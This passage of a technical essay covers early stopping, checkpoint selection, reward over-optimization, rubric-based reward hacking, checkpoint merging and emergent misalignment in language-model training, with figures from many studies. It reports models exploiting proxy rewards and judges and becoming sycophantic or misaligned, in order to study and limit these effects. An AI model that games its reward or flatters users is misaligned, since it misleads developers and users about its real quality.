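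Misalignment also depends on details of the data that seem unimportant. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports that misalignment dropped sharply when only the format of the examples changed, from requests for advice to coding tasks or the reverse. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), the size of the updates and the similarity between them did not reliably signal when misalignment was about to begin, although researchers had hoped that internal measurements would warn them before behaviour changed. For now, developers have to test the behaviour itself.

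Some developers cannot choose a checkpoint. OpenAI's fine-tuning service returned only the final GPT-4o model, so Schreiber and Goldstein lowered the learning rate to 3% of the default. The gap between the insecure-code and secure-code models shrank by 76.5%, from 2.38 points to 0.56, and the model kept 97.7% of the coding skill. A lower learning rate resembles early stopping because the weights move less over the same number of examples. Schreiber and Goldstein tried only one reduced rate, and some misalignment remained.

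### Rewards that keep rising after quality falls

Reinforcement learning can make a model worse even when the training examples contain nothing harmful. The reward is usually a measurable proxy for what developers want. One such proxy, OpenAI's thumbs-up ratings, contributed to GPT-4o's sycophancy. In reward over-optimization, the model learns to exploit the difference between the proxy and true quality, so the proxy score keeps rising while true quality peaks and then falls.

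Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect. Since human ratings are expensive, they let a reward model with 6 billion parameters play the part of the human judges and called its score the "gold" score. They used its preferences to train smaller reward models, then trained a language model to please one of those. The gold score rose and then fell, following this formula:

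R(d) = d · (α − β · log d)

R is the gain in gold score. The distance d is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained model and the original one, so it measures how far training has changed the model. α and β are constants fitted to each experiment, and β was smaller for larger reward models.

The peak is where the slope of R is zero:

α − β · log d − β = 0, so d* = e^(α/β − 1)

At this distance, the gain is β · d*. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, for example, the best distance is about 2.7 and the gain is about 1.36. At c times the best distance, the model keeps a share c · (1 − log c) of the best gain, whatever the constants:

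| Distance, as a multiple of the best one | Share of the best gain |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 33% |
| 0.5 | 85% |
| 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 61% |
| 2.72 | 0% |

Without a penalty on KL divergence, d grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps, so the table also applies approximately to training time. A run half as long as the best one loses 15% of the gain, and a run twice as long loses 39%. Stopping somewhat too soon therefore does less harm here than stopping too late, the opposite of what happened in the simple linear network of Springer and colleagues. The first row of the table is only a rough guide, because the formula does not hold for very small distances.

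Developers often add a penalty that keeps the trained model close to the original. In these experiments, the penalty had the same effect on the gold score as early stopping. It ended the rise sooner but did not improve the score at any given distance from the original. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. Their gold score also came from a model, so human ratings might peak elsewhere.

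*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) showed that the same formula fits methods such as DPO, which train on preferences without a separate reward model, so removing the reward model does not prevent overoptimization. The paper used GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold score.

The right distance also depends on how much preference data the proxy learned from. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit on the achievable gain and confirmed its form with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons:

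gain is roughly proportional to √(min(log M, K))

Once the KL divergence that the developer allows (K) exceeds the logarithm of the number of comparisons (M), further optimization brings no true gain and risks making the model worse. The benefit of more data grows slowly. In this simple form of the law, going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons justifies about 22% more divergence and raises the achievable gain by about 11%.

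### A stopping rule with a guarantee

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) proves that a developer can sometimes stop training before true reward falls, without measuring true reward. Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The proof treats the true reward and the proxy reward used in training as arrows in a space of possible behaviours, and it requires the developer to know the largest possible angle between them.

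Suppose the next training step points in a direction that makes an angle φ with the proxy. In the worst case, the true reward lies on the other side of the proxy, so the step makes an angle of φ + θ with it. The step is certain to increase true reward only if that sum is less than 90 degrees, which is the same as saying that cos φ is greater than sin θ. The developer can observe cos φ, because it determines how much proxy reward each unit of change in behaviour brings. The rule is therefore to stop when

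gain in proxy reward / change in behaviour < sin θ · (length of the proxy arrow)

If the angle is at most 30 degrees, sin θ is 0.5, and training should stop once a unit of change brings less than half the largest possible gain. For an algorithm that always climbs in the steepest direction, the gain per unit of change only shrinks as training goes on, so no later step would reach that threshold.

Karwowski and colleagues tried the rule on small artificial tasks, such as finding a way across a grid. True reward eventually fell in 19.3% of their experiments without the rule and in none with it, but agents trained with the rule missed out on 10% to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the task. The rule is based on the worst case, so it also stops runs in which the true reward would have kept rising. The researchers recommend it mainly where avoiding a fall is essential.

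Developers of language models would struggle to use this rule. They rarely know the angle between a reward and what they want, and the guarantee no longer holds if they underestimate that angle. They would also have to estimate how often the model takes each action in each situation, which is far harder for free text than for moves on a grid.

### Better judges and changing rewards

Recent experiments have found the same rise and fall when one AI model grades another against a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical questions. When GPT-4o-mini was the judge, the Qwen model's score on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, peaked at step 200. By step 450, the model had lost a quarter of its improvement. The judge often gave credit when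 an answer met only part of a criterion or just mentioned the right topic.

With a stronger judge, the HealthBench score kept improving until the end of the run and finished at 0.316, above the peak of 0.293 in the weak judge's run. Stopping at step 200 would therefore have been right only with the weak judge. But when other models compared answers without a rubric, they preferred the original model to the one trained with the stronger judge, because training had made the answers more complete but less accurate and less concise.

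Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a stopping signal that needs no second judge. They show the model the rubric, let it write answers, and then measure how much less probability the same model assigns to those answers without the rubric. The gap shrinks as the model learns to meet the rubric's criteria without seeing them. In all four of their main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the point where a panel of stronger judges gave its highest score. The training judge's score peaked at or near the end of every run. The signal is promising but coarse, since an error of 100 steps is large when quality peaks around step 200.

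Another option is to change the reward during training. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) randomly left out about 30% or 50% of the grading criteria at each step, so that the model could not rely on satisfying the same ones every time. They had a stronger judge score an 8-billion-parameter model on science questions. When the model was trained with the full rubric, its score peaked at 67.5% and fell to about 46% by step 600. With half the criteria left out, it peaked at 69.8% and fell to about 53%.

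Rubric dropout reduced the damage, but stopping early would have helped more. At its peak, the ordinary model scored about 14 points higher than the dropout model did at step 600, and the best result came from using dropout and stopping near step 200. But a developer needs the stronger judge to find the peak, and that judge cost at least 20 times as much per token as the training judge.

Evaluating a model during training may still be worth the cost, compared with relying on a simpler stopping rule. *EvalStop* (2026) compared ways to detect bad runs, in which the model had begun to exploit its reward. Stopping every run at a fixed point cut off 64.5% of the healthy ones. Stopping when training loss levelled off caught 38.3% of the bad runs and cut off 24.7% of the healthy ones. A rule based on evaluation scores cut off 1.5% of the healthy runs, and 98.3% of the runs it stopped were bad.

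To avoid extra evaluation, *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) ranks checkpoints by their training rewards on the problems where the model is most uncertain. This may reveal a model that has learned only the easy cases, but the method can still choose the wrong checkpoint if the training reward is also wrong on the hard problems.

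### Stopping before safe behaviour is complete

Stopping early may also leave a model without safety behaviour it was still learning. If the reward measures how well a model avoids harm, the formula from Gao and colleagues implies that a run stopped at a tenth of the best distance achieves only about a third of the possible improvement. Other abilities can also dip before they recover, as instruction-following did in Ren and colleagues' experiments.

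A good score early in safety training can also be misleading. In *An Emergent Mirage*, a handful of aligned examples seemed to undo misalignment almost immediately. The researchers later traced most of this effect to differences in answer length in their training data. When they made the lengths similar, the rapid improvement disappeared, and further training could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again. A developer who had stopped at the first good score would have thought the model was safer than it was.

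The evidence for this objection is indirect, because none of these experiments trained a model to refuse harmful requests and compared different stopping points. The objection is strongest for training meant to teach safe behaviour. When a developer fine-tunes an already safe model on code or medical text, a shorter run leaves more of the earlier safety training intact. But if the run mixes safety examples with other data, stopping it early to protect one behaviour may stop the model from fully learning another.

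## Why the stopping point has to be chosen case by case

Stopping early protects some abilities at the expense of others, so it is the right choice only if four things are true:

1. The fading ability matters for the model's intended use.
2. The decline is real and lasting, and not noise or a dip before a recovery.
3. Whatever further training would add is worth less than the ability it costs.
4. No cheaper remedy, such as replay or a different learning-rate schedule, would preserve the ability.

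Developers can't determine any of these from the loss curve. Loss doesn't measure how much an ability matters to users, and Singh and colleagues found that it can keep falling throughout a lasting decline in an ability. The same fall in loss may bring a large gain on one task and none on another. Developers also have to try a remedy to find out whether it works.

### Four checkpoints and three uses

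In a hypothetical case, a developer trains a model on 4 trillion tokens, saves four checkpoints, and gives each one its own learning-rate decay so that the comparison is fair. The model is gradually losing the ability to answer from a supplied document that contradicts what it has memorised. The tests are large enough that noise does not matter.

| Checkpoint (invented figures) | General score | Following the document | General score after fine-tuning |
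|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion tokens | 55 | 78 | 57 |
| 2 trillion tokens | 61 | 86 | 63 |
| 3 trillion tokens | 64 | 80 | 67 |
| 4 trillion tokens | 66 | 71 | 65 |

A company that runs a general question-answering service should use the final model. A law firm whose staff paste contracts into the prompt should use the checkpoint saved at 2 trillion tokens, and a hospital that plans to fine-tune the model on its own records should use the one saved at 3 trillion.

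Most users want some of both abilities. If a user weights the document score by w and the general score by 1 − w, the final model is best when w is below 0.18, the checkpoint from 3 trillion tokens when w is between 0.18 and 0.33, and the one from 2 trillion when w is higher. Two developers who agree on every number in the table could therefore choose different checkpoints because they weight the scores differently.

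A remedy such as replay would change the choice again. If replay had raised the final model's document score to 84 and lowered its general score to 65, the final model would beat the checkpoint from 3 trillion tokens on both scores. The checkpoint from 2 trillion would then be better only for a user with w above two thirds.

OLMo-1B showed a milder form of this conflict. In experiments by Springer and colleagues, its best checkpoint depended on the kind of fine-tuning that followed.

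### Recognising a peak

At 2 trillion tokens, the developer in the example sees the highest document score so far, but the score might still be rising. The developer can't tell that this was the peak until 3 trillion, after another quarter of the run. If the tests were noisier, the developer would have to wait for several poor results in a row, as a patience rule does. Stopping then saves the rest of the compute, but the developer still has to go back to a saved checkpoint.

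Developers can't reliably predict from a trial run when a capability will peak, because the timing can shift with the data, the width of the network or even the random seed.

### Picking a winner from noisy scores

A developer who picks the highest-scoring of many past checkpoints will tend to pick one whose score was raised by chance. Suppose 20 checkpoints all have a true accuracy of 70%, and the developer tests each one on a different set of 1,000 questions. Each score has a standard error of 1.45 points. The highest of the 20 scores will be, on average, 1.87 standard errors above the true accuracy, or about 2.7 points.

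| Equally good checkpoints compared | Average flattery, 1,000 questions | Average flattery, 100 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 points | 2.6 points |
| 5 | 1.7 points | 5.3 points |
| 20 | 2.7 points | 8.6 points |
| 100 | 3.6 points | 11.5 points |

The highest score among several checkpoints tends to overstate that checkpoint's ability, because it is partly luck. Giving every checkpoint the same questions reduces the overstatement. If any two checkpoints differ on 10% of 1,000 answers, the overstatement for the best of 20 falls to about 1.3 percentage points. To remove it, the developer has to test the chosen checkpoint again on new questions.

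*What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, describes a team that chose checkpoints with a 36-question test. When the team retested on 500 samples, the peak scores fell by 7 to 11 points. Luck alone would produce a drop of that size when picking the highest scorer among three to six equally good checkpoints with an accuracy near 50%. The version that had looked best in its family was still the best, but by a smaller margin.

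Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, measured how much developers gain by choosing among a run's checkpoints. They used 75 fine-tuning runs, mostly on mathematics, with models of up to 14 billion parameters and 10 to 31 checkpoints per run. In the median run, the best checkpoint scored 3.5 points higher than the worst. They then picked the checkpoint that was most accurate on half of the test questions. It beat the final checkpoint by an average of 1.33 points on those questions and 0.05 points on the other half.

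More validation questions improved the choice, but only slightly. In 60 of the mathematics runs, choosing by accuracy on about 300 separate questions gave a result 0.32 points better than choosing with 32, but the chosen checkpoint was still only 0.01 points better than the final one (95% interval −0.33 to +0.35). Choosing by validation loss, as in classical early stopping, gave checkpoints 0.70 points worse than the final one. Twelve new runs on common-sense questions showed the same pattern, with checkpoints chosen by accuracy scoring 0.09 points above the final one and those chosen by validation loss scoring 0.96 points below it.

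This is a good reason to keep the last checkpoint by default in short fine-tuning runs. It is weaker evidence about gradual capability loss, because the tests measured the skills being trained and the longest runs had only 756 steps. A 15-point decline, like the one in the invented example, would easily show up again in a fresh test.

A developer can guard against picking a checkpoint that scored well by chance by setting the selection rule in advance. To select a checkpoint of its language model, *PragReST* (2026) generated a new set of examples, removed any that overlapped with the training data, and took the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on the rest. It did not use the benchmarks it reported to make the selection.

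### Comparing unfinished checkpoints

A checkpoint from the middle of pre-training has not been through learning-rate decay, and decay raises some scores by itself. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on the Allen Institute's OLMo 2 models, describes training the 7-billion-parameter model on 4 trillion tokens, then on another 50 billion from the same mixture while lowering the learning rate to zero. Over those last 50 billion tokens, the model's average on a group of multiple-choice tests rose from 69.6 to 74.0, while its score on 200 mathematics problems went from 28.5 to 27.0, a difference well within the noise. A developer who compared the unfinished checkpoint with the finished model could easily attribute the effect of decay to the extra tokens.

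To compare checkpoints fairly, the developer has to finish each one with a learning-rate decay phase. If each phase takes a tenth of the full token budget, finishing 20 checkpoints takes as many tokens as two more full runs. With shorter phases of 50 billion tokens each, as in OLMo 2, 20 checkpoints would take 1 trillion tokens, or a quarter of that model's main pre-training stage. However, the checkpoints may rank differently after a short decay than after the long one planned for the final model.

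NVIDIA trained a 120-billion-parameter model on 25 trillion tokens, lowering the learning rate over the last 5 trillion. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) estimates that even four shorter learning-rate decays to check the model's progress could have used 4 trillion tokens, or 16% of the pre-training compute. The team instead merged checkpoints by averaging their weights.

Merging can stand in for decay because it reduces the influence of the latest updates. Suppose a developer saves a checkpoint θ₀ and then three more, and u₁, u₂ and u₃ are the changes in the weights from each checkpoint to the next. The average of the four is

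(θ₀ + θ₁ + θ₂ + θ₃) / 4 = θ₀ + ¾u₁ + ½u₂ + ¼u₃

Averaging checkpoints gives later updates less weight, as if the learning rate had been falling steadily. *WSM* (2025) derives this in general and shows which averaging weights imitate other decay schedules. A real decay phase would still produce a different model, because taking smaller steps would change the updates computed along the way.

While Nemotron's learning rate was constant, merged checkpoints scored 2 to 4 points higher than unmerged ones on an average of 12 benchmarks. The gap mostly closed during the actual learning rate decay. The team tried three merges at each point and reported the best, which slightly overstates the benefit of merging. Merging could also mislead a developer looking for a fading ability. These merges covered 125 to 500 billion tokens of training, so a merge could combine checkpoints from before and after the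 ability peaked and make the decline look later or smaller than it was.

### Training on and going back

Developers can avoid deciding mid-run when to stop by training to the end, keeping every checkpoint, and releasing an earlier one if it turns out to be better. Noticing a decline then matters more than stopping in time, because training past the peak wastes only the compute used after it.

For a developer who controls the whole process, this is mostly right. Storage is cheap compared with training. At two bytes per weight, 100 checkpoints of an 8-billion-parameter model take up 1.6 terabytes, though resuming a run exactly requires extra data about its state, which takes several times more space. Continuing to train also gives abilities that dip time in which they can recover. A developer can also release a model and then continue the run. Ettinger and colleagues released their 32-billion-parameter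 reasoning model after about five days of final reinforcement learning, then continued the best run for another 21 days to produce Olmo 3.1.

Returning to an earlier checkpoint works less well in several situations. Saved checkpoints don't help with a decline that nobody suspects, because the developer has to know which ability to test. An early pre-training checkpoint is also unfinished, so before releasing it the developer has to repeat the decay phase, any training on long documents, and all of post-training. If users discover the problem after release, the next model may already be in training, as GPT-5.5 was when OpenAI traced the source of its models' goblin habit.

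Some people have no earlier checkpoint to return to. Most people who download a model get only its final weights, and a customer whose fine-tuning service returns only the final model would have to shorten the run instead.

A developer with a fixed budget also has a reason to stop early. In the invented example, the law firm's best checkpoint came halfway through the run. A developer building a model only for that firm could use the remaining compute to test a remedy or improve fine-tuning.

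Finally, going back to an earlier checkpoint discards everything the model learned after it. If a user needs both an early ability and a late one, there may be no single checkpoint that has both.

### Merging checkpoints or sampling from several

Merging models might seem a way to combine an early ability with a late one, and there is fairly good evidence that it improves finished models. The OLMo 2 team tried six data mixtures for the decay phase. With each mixture, they trained three copies of the 7-billion-parameter model on the same data in different orders and averaged their weights. On three of the four measures, the merged model matched or beat the best single copy with every mixture.

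On the fourth measure, the 200 mathematics problems, merging failed badly with one mixture:

| Measure | Best single copy | Average of three copies |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice tests | 73.4 | 75.3 |
| Tests with written answers | 63.1 | 64.2 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 62.2 | 63.1 |
| Mathematics problems | 60.5 | 43.0 |

The report describes merging as consistently equal or better, but a 17.5-point drop is too large to be sampling noise on a 200-question test. Merging can therefore damage one ability while other scores improve, and developers should test a merged model as carefully as a trained one.

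Small tests can also make merging look better than it is. *MoganBert-TR* (2026) describes a Turkish language model whose developers averaged the main run with a decayed branch. On an internal test with 39 scored answers, the merge scored 71.8% and its better parent 69.2%, a difference of one answer. On a larger benchmark, the merge scored 77.66 and the decayed branch 77.92. The developers then released a second decayed branch, which used about 4.3% more compute and scored 0.75 points higher than the merge.

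In *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*, Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026) tested 22 merges of late checkpoints from Soofi S, a 30-billion-parameter model. The best merge raised German accuracy from 80.10% to 80.34% but lowered English accuracy from 77.39% to 77.28%. They kept the unmerged checkpoint, although a team that cared only about German could have chosen the merge.

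All these merges combined checkpoints from late in training, so they don't show whether merging can restore an ability that faded much earlier. The closest evidence comes from Harmon and colleagues, who found that averaging text models from before and after post-training did not reliably reduce forgetting.

Another option is to keep the checkpoints separate and draw answers from several of them, as Li and colleagues did when they spread 64 answers over eight checkpoints. Besides counting the problems with at least one right answer, they tried two ways of settling on a single answer. The figures are gains in percentage points over the final checkpoint alone:

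| How an answer counts as correct | AIME 2024 | AMC 2023 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one of 64 answers is right | Over 19 | Over 13 | Over 4 |
| The most common answer is right | Over 8 | Over 7 | Over 7 |
| A reward model picks the right answer | Over 7 | Over 8 | Over 1 |

On an AIME, a gain of 8 points is only two or three problems. The second row's results are the most useful in practice because nobody has to know the right answer in advance. Mixing checkpoints also beat mixing the final model with two unrelated models by 4 to 9 points.

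Sampling from checkpoints doesn't increase the number of answers, but the developer has to store and run eight models of about 14 gigabytes each. Li and colleagues reduced the storage with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest of the model unchanged, so each checkpoint contains only the added weights.

A majority vote is a poor way to recover an ability that most of the checkpoints have lost, because they would outvote the few that still have it. In the invented example, the developer would do better to send questions about documents to the checkpoint saved at 2 trillion tokens and everything else to the final model. That requires running two models and recognising which questions are about documents.

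### How developers choose the released checkpoint

Reports on open models show that developers often depart from the planned end of a run, and that the released model is often not simply the last checkpoint:

| Model | Plan | What the developers did |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | Schedule for 5 trillion tokens | Stopped at 4 trillion, then averaged three decayed copies |
| Olmo 3 7B | Schedule for 5 trillion tokens | Extended it to 5.93 trillion |
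| Olmo 3 32B | Schedule for 5.93 trillion tokens | Stopped at 5.5 trillion |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 25 trillion tokens | Chose a merge covering 500 billion tokens for post-training |
| Soofi S | A last decay stage of 0.3 trillion tokens | Ran the stage, then went back to the checkpoint before it |

The OLMo 2 team cut its 7-billion-parameter run short to save compute, because earlier experience suggested that a quick decay could replace the end of the schedule with little loss. Droste and colleagues discarded their last stage, about 1% of the training tokens, because it brought no clear improvement on benchmarks. Neither team was trying to protect an ability the model was losing.

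Human judgement doesn't always settle the choice either. The released version of *PAN 2* (2026), a model that simulates environments, is a merge of 70% of one checkpoint and 30% of a later one. Reviewers slightly preferred it to two other merges, but the differences were within the margin of error.

*Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) reports that most papers on reinforcement learning with checkable answers don't specify how they selected a checkpoint. In its own experiments, taking the best checkpoint instead of one at a fixed point in training raised the average score by 1.98 points for existing methods and 1.71 for the new ones. A reader who doesn't know how the checkpoint was chosen could wrongly credit a gain of that size to the method.

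Open checkpoints let outsiders verify what a developer released. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) compared the digital fingerprints of OLMo 2 1B's files and found that the released weights did not match the final checkpoint of the run named as their source. But Droste and colleagues note that most open releases consist of the weights alone, with little information about how the developers trained the model.

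Closed labs give outsiders even less evidence. Without the intermediate checkpoints, outsiders cannot tell whether an earlier one was better at some task, how many the company compared, or whether it chose which one to release using the same tests it later published. They can compare one released version with the next, but a lower score in the newer version could come from different data, different post-training or a server fault, so it would not show that an ability had declined during a training run.
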